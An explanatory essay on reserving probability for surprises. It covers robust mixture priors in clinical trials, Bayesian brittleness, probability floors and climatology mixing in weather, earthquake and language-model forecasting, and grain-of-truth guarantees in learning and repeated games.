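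Making Q ten times as wide lowers the reserve's log posterior odds by about 2.3 nats, the same as dividing its prior odds by ten. A designer who sets epsilon at 50 percent but makes Q extremely vague has therefore reserved very little in practice.

### Robust priors in clinical trials

A clinical trial normally compares a new treatment with a control group. Statisticians can often build a prior from the results of control patients in earlier trials, and so recruit fewer control patients for the new one. This is risky because today's patients may differ from those in the earlier trials.

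In *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (2014), Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues built a prior from past trials and added a weakly informative component, so that the analysis would discard the old data faster if the new data disagreed. They illustrated the method with an early-stage trial that used control groups from four previous studies. Holzhauer and Weber, in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, call the method the de facto standard.

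Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, tested how the choice of reserve affects the results. One of their simulated trials has 20 patients and borrows from an earlier study of 15, with outcomes that vary by a standard deviation of 1. A common reserve in such trials is a bell curve that carries as much information as one patient, which here means a variance of 1. The next table applies the formula above to these sample sizes, with epsilon at 50 percent and the reserve centred on the earlier study's mean.

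| Distance between new and old means | Weight of a reserve with variance 1 | Weight of a reserve with variance 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.52 | 48% | 5% |
| 2.07 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Both reserves receive most of the weight when the conflict is extreme. But at a distance of 0.52, which Weru and colleagues class as moderate conflict, the old study keeps 95 percent of the weight with the vaguer reserve.

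They judged each design mainly by its type I error rate, the chance of declaring a useless treatment effective, which regulators usually ask to see. This rate depends heavily on where the reserve is centred. If the centre is the old study's mean, the error rate climbs towards 100 percent as the conflict grows, even though the analysis has by then discarded the old study. This happens because the reserve itself counts as one extra patient with the old average outcome. If the two means are 10 apart, it shifts the estimate from 20 real patients by 10/21, or about 0.48, which is twice the standard error.

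Weru and colleagues found two remedies that work for both testing and estimation. The first is a reserve with heavier tails than a bell curve, whose influence fades when the data are far from it. It slightly raises the error rate when the conflict is moderate. The second is a reserve centred on the new data, which has a precedent in Berger and Berliner's work. This uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. They saw no harm from this in their simulations, but the posterior more often had two peaks. The average of such a posterior can fall at a value that is unlikely under both components, which would make it a poor basis for action.

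An agent that is unsure what epsilon should be could give it its own prior, but Weru and colleagues cite a result that this leads to the same inference as fixing epsilon at that prior's mean. The mixed prior is a weighted average, so an agent that thinks the right epsilon is equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent can use 2 percent.

### Choosing the weight and spread together

Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, argue that statisticians have been wrong to avoid reserve components with large variance. In their view, Lindley's paradox arises only because people increase the variance without also increasing the component's prior weight.

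One example is a trial with 150 patients on the treatment and 50 controls, plus historical data worth another 100 controls. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the treatment works exceeds 95 percent. Without the historical data, the type I error rate is 5 percent, and the trial has a 60 percent chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.31.

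When epsilon was 50 percent and the reserved part of the prior had a variance of 10^100, the analysis kept relying on the historical data. If current controls did better than past ones by 0.5, the historical data lowered the estimate for the control group and made an ineffective treatment look effective, so the type I error rate reached 100 percent.

For a wide reserve, the 1/R² term in the formula is negligible, so epsilon and the spread matter only through [epsilon / (1 − epsilon)] / R. Raising the reserve's prior odds in proportion to R therefore leaves its posterior weight unchanged. Ratta and colleagues' printed formula appears to invert R, but the pairs they tested fit the version derived here. Four of those pairs appear below, where "drift" is the difference between the true mean of today's controls and the historical mean.

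| Epsilon | Variance of the reserve | Chance of detecting the effect, no drift | Highest type I error, drift between −5 and 5 | Type I error at a drift of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 80.3% | 16.8% | 99.1% |
| 0.67 | 4 | 80.2% | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 80.2% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.89 | 64 | 80.2% | 16.5% | 5.7% |

The pairs behave almost identically unless the drift is enormous. At a drift of 50 standard deviations, a reserve with variance 1 shifts the estimate for the 50 controls by 0.98 and the estimate for the 150 treated patients by 0.33. This creates a false treatment effect of 0.65, about four standard errors. The widest reserve in the table produces almost no shift. But a drift that large is unrealistic in medicine, and at moderate drifts the error rate rises to more than three times its intended level with every pair.

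Moderate conflict is harder to handle because the data are too far from the old mean to ignore but not far enough to shift most of the weight to the alternative. Holzhauer and Weber describe a method that replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a continuous parameter for how much old trials differ from new ones. The parameter's prior peaks sharply at zero and has long tails. They report that this method does better than the standard mixture at moderate conflict. Their example, on the heart risks of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, doesn't test this because all four of their analyses led to similar conclusions.

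Ratta and colleagues also suggest a better way to choose epsilon. They fix a very wide reserve, then ask clinicians what result in the control group would make them 50 percent confident that the old data are relevant. They then solve for the epsilon that gives even odds at that result. In their trial, if the reserve has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the clinicians answer 0.5, epsilon is 98.9 percent. If the new controls match the old ones exactly, the reserve's weight falls to 1.5 percent.

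An epsilon of 98.9 percent makes sense given how vague the reserve is, although it would look absurd as a statement of doubt about the old data. The designer of an AI agent could set epsilon the same way, by deciding which observations should make the agent doubt its main model and working backward from them. This method does not settle how much the reserve worsens the agent's performance in ordinary use or how quickly the agent recovers.

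### The brittleness objection

If a tiny reserve can overturn an agent's conclusions, a tiny mistake in the prior might do so too. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove that, under weak conditions and with sufficiently precise measurements, an arbitrarily small change to a model can produce almost any conclusion that was possible under the original model, and more data don't remove the problem. They measure the size of a change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

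One of their examples is estimating the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation, 0.5. The original model has a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, and values of θ near 1 mean that the average is near 1. Under this model, the posterior estimate of the average is 0.5. The altered model is almost identical, except that for every θ below 0.999 it makes observations in a very narrow gap around 0.5 a billion times less probable. Observing 0.5 therefore makes every θ below 0.999 very improbable, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. The gap can be arbitrarily narrow, as long as the measurement error is smaller than the gap.

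Owhadi and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody would choose such a model without knowing the observation in advance. They argue that sensitivity analysis always means searching for the worst prior given the data, so the objection would rule out the whole method. But they accept that worst-case ranges are not the only measure of robustness.

The reply is stronger for an agent that fixes Q before it sees any data. Suppose its main model's predictions are correct. Then m_Q/m_P has at most a 1 in K chance of ever reaching K, by Ville's inequality, which Schultzberg and Frånberg use to limit false alarms in online experiments. With an epsilon of 1 percent, the reserve reaches even odds when the ratio reaches 99. The chance that it ever wrongly reaches even odds is therefore at most 1 in 99, whatever Q is and however long the agent runs.

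Another objection is that a designer could forbid the worst priors, because they make the observed data absurdly improbable. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) reply in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* that this would also limit learning. If every hypothesis has to give the data the same probability, the posterior equals the prior and the agent learns nothing. In one of their examples, the quantity of interest is at most 0.5 before the data arrive. If the probability that each hypothesis gives the data may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the upper limit after the data is 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it is 0.99. Even a tolerance of 10 percent on each observation gives a limit of about 0.98 after twenty observations.

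They also show that a tiny reserve causes this kind of instability. Suppose the truth lies outside the support of P, and Q is concentrated on the truth. For any positive epsilon, the posterior from the mixed prior converges on the truth, while the posterior from P alone stays a fixed distance away. The two priors differ by at most epsilon in total variation, but they lead to different beliefs. A numerical analyst would call this a defect, because a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. The reserve is meant to have this effect, so that an agent can recover from a mistake.

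Much of the disagreement depends on how to measure a small change. A prior of one in a million is almost the same as zero in total variation, but infinitely different in Kullback–Leibler divergence if the distribution in use is the one with the zero. This divergence is the average extra log loss from using one distribution when another is correct. Owhadi and Scovel (2016), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, find that Bayesian conclusions are robust to changes that are small in this stricter sense. But they warn that common approximation methods guarantee closeness in total variation at best. Such a method could delete a reserve of one in a million and still count as accurate. A particle filter does this when it leaves an unlikely region empty.

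Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn from it lands heads ten times. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 91 percent, and you would still get 91 percent if you miscounted the fair coins as 99. Digital sensors also have finitely many outputs, but this is only limited reassurance, because the brittleness results extend to finely divided versions of continuous quantities. Abandoning Bayes' rule might not help either, since *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that the problem does not appear to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

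A more practical danger is that the main model is slightly wrong, in which case Ville's inequality offers no protection. Suppose the robot's main model has a defect rate of 16.7 percent, and the 1 percent reserve is for the hypothesis that a saboteur has raised the rate to 18 percent. In fact, ordinary wear has raised it to 17.5 percent, with no sabotage. The sabotage hypothesis is closer to the true rate, so it gains about 0.00016 nats per widget and becomes more probable than the main model after about 28,000 widgets. Cutting epsilon to one in a million only delays this to about 86,000.

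Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a remedy for small errors like this. The agent conditions on the data being close to what it observed, rather than on the exact data. In practice, this roughly means raising the likelihood to a power below one. If the robot reduced that power as data accumulated, so that any number of widgets counted as at most 1,000, the sabotage hypothesis could gain at most 0.16 nats. A run of fifty defective widgets would still count almost in full. But the robot could never learn about a real saboteur whose effect was that small. Coarsening also hasn't been proven to cure brittleness in general, which *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) described as a topic of current research.

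Mildner and colleagues change the updating rule itself, so that an agent can come to believe even a hypothesis with a prior of zero. Bayes' rule is equivalent to choosing the beliefs that minimise the expected log loss on the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. That divergence is infinite for beliefs that give any probability to a hypothesis the prior ruled out. They replace the divergence with a penalty that has a maximum, such as a multiple of total variation, so that enough evidence can outweigh it. If the inspection robot's maximum penalty were 10 nats, it would abandon A for C by the tenth defective widget in a row, even with a prior of zero on C. The robot would still need C in its hypothesis class, and it would no longer be following Bayes' rule.

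## Mixing and probability floors in forecasting

Forecasters also apply epsilon-contamination to finished forecasts by mixing each one with a more cautious forecast. Some instead set a probability floor, a fixed positive number that no forecast may fall below. Either method stops a forecaster from giving zero probability to something that then happens. But the reserved share stays fixed, so the forecaster can be penalized for the same mistake every day, whereas an agent with a reserve inside its prior is penalized only once.

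### Zeros and Kelly betting

If a forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, their average log loss becomes infinite, however good their other forecasts are. Something similar happens to a gambler who reinvests everything. In 1956, J. L. Kelly studied a gambler who divides a whole fortune among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Such a gambler stakes nothing on an outcome they give zero probability, and is ruined if it occurs.

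Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from the long-run climate record, so a bet on weather that occurs 25 percent of the time pays four times the stake. One gambler uses a forecast that rules out cold weather. Another mixes the same forecast with the climate record, giving the record 5 percent of the weight.

| Weather | Climate record | Forecast | Fortune multiplied by, without mixing | Fortune multiplied by, with mixing |
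|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mild | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Hot | 25% | 60% | 2.40 | 2.33 |

Each multiplier is the gambler's probability for the outcome divided by the climate record's. Its logarithm is the climate record's log loss minus the gambler's, so an advantage in log loss is also the rate at which the gambler's money grows. *Probabilistic skill in ensemble seasonal forecasts* (Smith, Du and colleagues, 2015) tested climate models on sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific. At the longer forecast ranges, most models beat the climate record by about 0.25 bits per forecast, so a Kelly gambler using them would have gained about 19 percent per bet.

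This argument for log loss applies only when losses compound. Someone who bets one dollar a day loses only that dollar when an event they gave zero probability happens, and can bet again the next day.

### Mixing weather forecasts with the climate record

Weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to get an ensemble of possible temperatures. To turn the ensemble into a probability distribution, a forecaster can put a small bell curve around each temperature and average the curves. The resulting density is tiny at temperatures far from every run. If the curves have a standard deviation of one degree and the actual temperature is ten degrees from the nearest run, the log loss is at least 51 nats.

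Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *From Ensemble Forecasts to Predictive Distribution Functions*, limit such losses by mixing every forecast with climatology, the distribution of past temperatures at that place and time of year. If p is the density from the ensemble and q is the density from climatology, the final forecast for a temperature y is

r(y) = (1 − epsilon) × p(y) + epsilon × q(y)

The first term can't be negative, so r(y) is at least epsilon × q(y). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

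−log r(y) ≤ −log q(y) − log(epsilon)

The mixed forecast's loss therefore never exceeds climatology's by more than −log(epsilon), however badly the weather model fails.

One of their tests used temperatures on Heligoland, a German island in the North Sea. The forecasts came from a 51-run ensemble and covered 2001 to 2005. The climatology was built from 1981 to 2000 data, using only days within 20 days of the same calendar date. For forecasts ten days ahead, the fitted epsilon was 0.051, which caps the excess loss at 2.97 nats. Mixing can also worsen a good forecast, but by at most 0.05 nats with this epsilon.

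Bröcker and Smith chose epsilon, together with the widths and positions of the bell curves, by minimising the average log loss over past forecasts. They checked the results by repeatedly fitting to nine tenths of the data and scoring the remaining tenth. They warn that the fit can settle on a poor solution in which very wide bell curves cover the model's failures and climatology contributes little. This makes every forecast vaguer, including the good ones. They suggest penalising wide curves if this happens, though they did not need to for their own data.

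They also tried a rival method, Bayesian model averaging, with and without climatology. Its performance varied considerably more without climatology, though they published no figures for this comparison. They add that earlier versions, which left climatology out, often had less skill.

A simple calculation shows what determines the best epsilon. Suppose the weather model gives essentially zero density to a fraction f of outcomes, and gives each of the others R times the density that climatology does. The average loss is then lowest when

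epsilon = f × R / (R − 1)

If the model fails once in 100 forecasts, the best epsilon is 1.1 percent when R is 10 and 3 percent when R is 1.5. Because epsilon also rises when the model adds little to the climate record, a fitted epsilon of 5.1 percent doesn't mean that 5.1 percent of forecasts failed. Bröcker and Smith suggest interpreting epsilon as a measure of uncertainty about the forecast itself.

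The fit needs enough past forecasts to include some failures. *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (Higgins, Du and Smith, 2018) tests this with four imperfect models of a simple chaotic system. It compares parameters fitted to hundreds of archives of 40 forecasts each, about as many as seasonal forecasters have, with parameters fitted to 2,048 forecasts. The fitted share varied widely across the small archives. At short range, where failures are rare, a small archive often contained none, and the fit then reserved too little. The fits to small archives, which also set the widths of the bell curves, often made forecasts about 1 bit (0.69 nats) worse.

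Bröcker and Smith note that the protection from climatology extends only to temperatures within the range of the historical record. If a heatwave exceeds anything recorded, q(y) may also be close to zero, and a loss close to climatology's would then still be large.

Smith and colleagues used the same mixing for their seasonal forecasts, and report that the approach has influenced the forecasts that weather centres issue.

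### Surprises in earthquake forecasts

Earthquake forecasters have no equivalent of a weather model, only a short record of where earthquakes have happened. Kagan and Jackson (2000), in *Probabilistic forecasting of earthquakes*, smoothed that record to forecast where earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more would occur. They assumed that 1 percent of earthquakes would be surprises, and spread that probability evenly over the areas with no earthquakes since 1977. If an earthquake struck one of those areas, their forecast's log loss would be 4.6 nats higher than if they had spread all their probability evenly over those areas.

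The likelihood test used to score the forecast multiplies together the probabilities of everything that happened, so a single earthquake in an area given zero probability would have reduced the product to zero.

Later tests also penalise forecasts of zero this severely. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) compares five models that divide Italy and its surroundings into 8,993 cells. Every day, each model forecasts the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each cell over the next seven days. If the forecast is x and the actual number is y, the loss is x − y log x, so the loss is infinite if such an earthquake occurs in a cell with a forecast of zero. Brehmer and colleagues keep this rule and say that forecasts of zero do not occur in typical practice, so it is up to modellers to avoid them.

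Some of the Italian forecasts are below 10^-7. An earthquake in a cell with a forecast of 10^-7 adds 16 nats to the loss. Because the weekly forecasts overlap, the same earthquake falls within seven of them and could add 113 nats in total. Spread over the 5,514 days of the test, this would raise a model's average loss by about 0.02, which is as large as the gap between the two best models.

Such a low rate is nearly impossible to check in any one cell, because it implies one earthquake in about 190,000 years. In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer raise a related problem with the global tests run by CSEP, a project that evaluates earthquake forecasts. These tests use more than 6.4 million cells but only a handful of earthquakes, so they can hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer recommend larger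 cells where earthquakes are rare. A larger cell would also add many tiny rates together, so the test would depend less on the exact size of each. They consider earthquake testing a good example for other fields, since many proposed wildfire models would give real data a likelihood of zero.

### Pooling forecasts

The method used to combine forecasts affects how much harm one mistaken zero can do. Suppose three forecasters give an outcome probabilities of 20, 30 and 0 percent. Averaging them gives about 17 percent. Multiplying each outcome's three probabilities together and rescaling the products to sum to one gives this outcome zero, whatever probabilities the other two forecasters gave it.

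Averaging forecasts gives the same kind of guarantee as mixing with climatology. The average of K forecasts gives every outcome at least 1/K of the probability the best forecaster gave it, so its log loss is at most log K above the best forecaster's, or 1.1 nats with three forecasters.

Multiplying probabilities lets one forecaster veto a hypothesis by giving it a near-zero probability, and sometimes that is right. If two people judge from the timetable that a flight will probably leave, and a third has seen the cancellation notice, the third person's near-zero should determine the combined forecast. Multiplying also suits forecasters who have independent evidence, because independent likelihood ratios multiply under Bayes' rule. But a zero from any forecaster makes the combined probability zero, even if that forecaster gave zero only because they were missing the hypothesis.

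A compromise is to average the log odds but keep every forecast away from zero, because a single forecast of zero would override all the others. Murphy (2026) tested this in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, using a language-model agent that researches each question in several independent runs. The agent's software limits every submitted probability to between 2 and 98 percent, or between 5 and 95 percent if the run reaches its step limit. Averaging the log odds did slightly better than averaging the probabilities.

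Probability floors greatly reduce how far one near-zero forecast can pull down the combined forecast. Suppose four runs give an event a 50 percent chance and a fifth gives it one in a million. Averaging the probabilities gives 40 percent, but averaging the log odds gives only 6 percent. Raising the fifth run's answer to 2 percent before averaging the log odds gives 31 percent.

The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts using a median that gives more weight to recent ones, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A single forecast of zero usually has little effect on a median, but if most forecasts are zero, the median is zero too.

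A weighted average can also give almost no weight to a useful forecaster if the weights are fitted to too little data. Higgins and colleagues found that when they combined their four models using small archives, useful models often got weights at or near zero, which made the combined forecasts worse. In Brehmer and colleagues' Italian test, two of the five models were weighted averages of the other three. One had the lowest loss of the five, at 2.69, but the other scored 2.73, slightly worse than the best single model, at 2.71.

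### Floors for human and AI forecasters

On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, so the largest possible log loss is 6.9 nats. For questions about a quantity, it adds a flat density of 0.01 to every forecast, which works like a mixture with a uniform reserve component. If the quantity can take only a limited number of values, the minimum probability for each is 0.01 divided by that number. Without this division, a floor can use up all the probability. For example, a floor of 0.1 percent on each of a thousand outcomes adds up to 100 percent, which leaves the forecaster none to assign.

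A forecaster can also avoid zeros by smoothing raw frequencies. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) estimates how often several of a game's statistics will all reach given thresholds, sometimes from only 20 past games. If this happened in none of the 20, the raw frequency is zero. The paper instead uses (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of times it happened in n games, which gives 4.5 percent in this case. This is the inspection robot's formula for an even prior over all defect rates. The paper reports that it greatly improved log loss compared with the raw frequencies.

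Developers of language-model forecasters use similar limits. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding it for how well its forecasts scored. They limited its probabilities to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. When they trained with log loss, this capped the penalty for a valid forecast at 6.9 nats, below the 8-nat penalty for an unreadable answer. Without the limit, a confidently wrong forecast could have been penalized more than an unreadable one. They acknowledge that the limit reduces the penalty for overconfidence about rare events.

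The paper compares five versions of the model trained with different scoring rules. On 965 new questions, the version trained on log loss had an average log loss of 0.513, compared with 0.559 for the untrained model. The average was 0.519 for a version trained on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). All five versions had the same limits, so these results don't show how the limits affected the scores.

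Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with prediction-market prices on 230 events in *Forecast-Dojo*. They reported Brier scores and accuracy, which both stay finite even when a model gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs. Every model did worse than the market on both measures. When a model gave no usable forecast, they assigned equal probabilities to every outcome.

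### Changing the forecast or changing the score

A floor on the forecast and a floor on the score can both cap the loss at 6.9 nats, but they reward different behaviour. Turtel and colleagues put the floor on the forecast. They score a report of zero as 0.1 percent, so the model loses a little even when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster can't gain by reporting anything other than its real probability, although all reports below 0.1 percent get the same score.

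*AlphaBet* (2026) considers a rule that leaves the forecast unchanged but uses a probability of at least 0.1 percent to compute the score. A forecaster who reports zero then has no loss if the event doesn't happen and a loss of 6.9 nats if it does. If the forecaster thinks the event has a 0.1 percent chance, an honest report has the same loss if the event happens and an extra loss of 0.001 nats if it doesn't, so reporting zero is better on average. The same is true for any probability below about 0.27 percent.

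The gain is tiny, but because of it this rule rewards mistaken zeros instead of preventing them. A score is proper only if honest reports do at least as well on average as any others, so this score is no longer proper. *AlphaBet* notes that the Brier score needs no floor because it never becomes infinite.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between a small probability and zero. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.998 and a forecast of zero scores 1. Training on the Brier score therefore gives a forecaster almost no incentive to reserve probability for surprises.

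Bröcker and Smith accept changes to the score when fitting a model, but not when judging its forecasts. During fitting, they replaced any density of zero with the smallest nonzero density in the data. They admit they can't fully justify this in theory, but it worked better in practice. When they evaluated the forecasts, they used the unmodified log loss and relied on climatology to keep it finite. They argue that if an evaluator drops the worst results, the score no longer measures the growth of a gambler's fortune, because gamblers can't undo a bankruptcy. People working in energy markets and air traffic control can't discard their worst results either, as competitors can in sailing.

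A capped score makes more sense when a low probability isn't a real failure. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) tests whether one model's prediction of how an equation continues helps a second model predict the actual text, symbol by symbol. If the equation ends in "A + B" but the first model predicted "B + A", the second model may give the next symbol a very low probability, even though the prediction was mathematically correct. Capping the loss for each symbol prevents this one mismatch from outweighing everything the prediction got right.

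The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored the same language-model forecasts in two ways. More capable models did better on the Brier score for whether a quantity would pass a single threshold, but they did worse at long range on a score that covers the whole distribution, because their forecasts were poor in the upper tail.

### When extreme probabilities are justified

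A floor protects against mistaken zeros, but it also distorts small probabilities that are correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A well-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10 percent each and the other 95 about 0.5 percent each. The paper uses the example to criticise calibration as a measure of skill, but the example also shows how a floor can distort a forecast, since a floor of 1 percent would overstate the chances of all 95 outsiders.

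Suppose the forecaster answers 100 separate questions, one per cardinal, and a front-runner wins. The forecaster's total log loss is 3.2 nats, compared with 5.6 for someone who gives every cardinal 1 percent. If a rule like Murphy's raises the 95 low forecasts to 2 percent, the loss rises to 4.6 nats, which erases more than half of the informed forecaster's advantage. Even if an outsider wins, the floor slightly increases the total loss, because it adds more loss on the other 94 outsiders than it removes on the winner. Metaculus's floor of 0.1 percent would change none of these forecasts.

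Paleka and colleagues also give an argument in favour of limits, which is that the recorded answers are sometimes wrong. An earlier study that used a language model to look up the outcomes of forecasting questions got 1 to 5 percent of them wrong. If a fraction η of answers are reversed at random, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest expected log loss comes from limiting forecasts to between t and 1 − t, where

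t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

When 1 percent of answers are wrong, the best limit is about 2 percent, the same as Murphy's, but it lowers the average log loss by only 0.0002 nats. When 5 percent are wrong, the best limit is 9 percent and lowers the average log loss by 0.005 nats.

The gain is larger if most questions are about rare events. Suppose every event has a true probability of one in 10,000 and 1 percent of the recorded answers are wrong. About 1 percent of the questions will be recorded as "yes", nearly always by mistake. A forecaster who reports 1 percent has a log loss about 0.04 nats lower than one who reports the true probability.

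That forecaster is predicting what will be recorded rather than whether the event will happen. This is a good way to earn a high score, but someone who acts on the forecast may spend a hundred times too much on preventing the event. An agent could avoid this by submitting the limited forecast for scoring and acting on its original one. But if the original probability was a mistaken zero, the floor would protect only the agent's score, and the agent would still act as if the event were impossible.

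## What a grain of truth guarantees

Game theorists say a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis some positive weight. Unlike a floor on forecasts, this property guarantees accurate forecasts in the long run and limits the total forecasting error while the agent learns. It doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes.

### The dominance inequality

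Let T be the true probability distribution over sequences of observations, and let M be the agent's mixture of its hypotheses' predictions. If T is one of those hypotheses and has prior weight w, then for every sequence x

M(x) ≥ w × T(x)

M dominates T, in the terminology of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016). Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start by at most ln(1/w), which is the limit that applied to the inspection robot.

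The limit holds for every sequence, so it also holds for the average over the sequences that T produces. This average is the sum of the expected excess losses on each observation, none of which can be negative. Because the sum stays finite over infinitely many observations, these losses must shrink towards zero, so the agent's forecasts must approach the true probabilities.

The limit on log loss also limits how often the agent can be badly wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast that is off by 10 percentage points or more has an expected excess loss of at least 0.02 nats. So an agent that started with a weight of one in a million on the truth will, on average, make at most about 690 such errors, however long it runs.

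If the true sequence is deterministic, the limit is much tighter. When the observation the agent thought most likely doesn't occur, the agent must have given the actual one a probability of at most one half. Each such error therefore at least halves M(x), which can never fall below w. Leike uses this argument to show that the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) errors, or 19 for a weight of one in a million.

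None of these limits determines when the errors occur. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a machine works normally for a million widgets and then breaks. An agent could forecast almost perfectly until the millionth widget and make all its errors after that.

A designer who doesn't know what the truth might look like can use a very large hypothesis class. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computer programs that gives an n-bit program a weight of about 2^-n. If a 1,000-bit program generates the agent's observations, the agent has an excess loss of at most 693 nats and makes at most 1,000 errors. But no program can compute Solomonoff's forecasts exactly.

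No computable forecaster can have a grain of truth for every computable sequence. Given any forecaster, we can define a sequence of zeros and ones in which the next digit is always the one to which the forecaster assigns less probability. Leike points out that the forecaster then has at least an even chance of error at every step, even though the sequence is deterministic. If the forecaster is a computer program, another program can run it to produce this sequence, so the sequence is computable too. In a competitive game, a rival may have good reason to play exactly this sequence.

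### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result that covers all future events at once, not only the next observation. It requires absolute continuity, meaning that every event with probability zero under M also has probability zero under T. If this holds, then with true probability one the agent's beliefs merge with the truth, which means that the largest gap, over all future events, between the agent's probability and the true one shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

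These events include ones that no finite number of observations could confirm. Leike's example is the claim that all ravens are black. If the true distribution never produces a raven of another colour, and the agent's prior dominates that distribution, the agent's probability for the claim approaches one as it sees more ravens.

Dominance implies absolute continuity, but the converse is false. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is fair. In fact the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails, and is fair from then on. After n heads in a row, the agent's probability for the sequence is (3/4)^n times the true one, which falls below any fixed fraction as n grows, so M doesn't dominate T. Absolute continuity still holds, because the first tails is certain to come and the agent's forecasts are exactly right afterwards. The agent's total excess loss averages only 0.17 nats,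 although on a single sequence it can be arbitrarily large if the run of heads is long enough.

Giving every finite sequence a positive probability is not enough for merging. Suppose the inspection robot considers only the hypothesis that one widget in three is defective, and the true rate is one in six. The robot gives every finite sequence of widgets a positive probability, but its forecasts will never improve. It gives zero probability to a long-run rate of one in six, which is certain to occur.

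The robot that spreads its prior evenly over all defect rates does better, since its forecasts approach the true rate. But because it gives every exact rate zero probability, its beliefs about the long run never fully merge with the truth. Leike cites a proof that no forecaster can fully merge with every possible rate. The robot's excess loss also grows without limit, but very slowly. It is at most ln(n + 1) nats after n widgets, or 13.8 nats after a million.

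### Players who learn to predict one another

An agent often has to learn how other agents behave while they are learning about it. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem for players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and maximises its expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. Each also has a prior over the others' possible strategies, which are rules for choosing a move after any history of play.

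Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another's moves. Their play also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The first result follows from merging. The second follows because each player already chooses the best plan given its forecasts, and those forecasts are now nearly correct. The result covers only the players' actual play, because they may still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

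Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann's payoffs in each round are as follows, and Bob's are the mirror image.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player considers only strategies of the form G(n), which cooperate until round n and then defect forever. If the other player defects earlier, G(n) defects forever from the next round. G(∞) never defects first.

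Suppose a payoff one round later counts for 0.9 times as much. Ann gives nearly all her probability to two of Bob's possible strategies, G(10) with probability q and G(∞) with probability 1 − q, and gives a little to each of the others. In round 9 she compares two plans:

1. If she defects, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 14 in total.
2. If she keeps cooperating and Bob turns out to be playing G(10), she gets 3 now, 0 in round 10, and 1 in every later round, which is worth 11.1.
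3. If she keeps cooperating and Bob is playing G(∞), she gets 3 in every round, which is worth 30.
4. Cooperating is therefore worth 30 − 18.9q, so she defects if q is above about 85 percent.

Whatever Ann's prior over the strategies in the class, her best strategy is also in the class. Once anyone has defected, she expects Bob to defect forever, so she should do the same. Before that, she only has to decide when to defect first. If she chooses round 9, she is playing G(9), and if she never defects first, she is playing G(∞). The same is true of Bob. So if each player gives every strategy in the class some weight, both priors contain a grain of truth, and the players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

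The second outcome can be bad. Suppose Ann puts q at 90 percent, but Bob is playing G(∞). She defects in round 9 and gets 14 instead of 30. From round 10, G(10) and G(∞) both defect forever, so she predicts Bob's moves perfectly but can never learn from them that he would have kept cooperating.

### Best responses outside the class

This example works because the class is very small. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if we add tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

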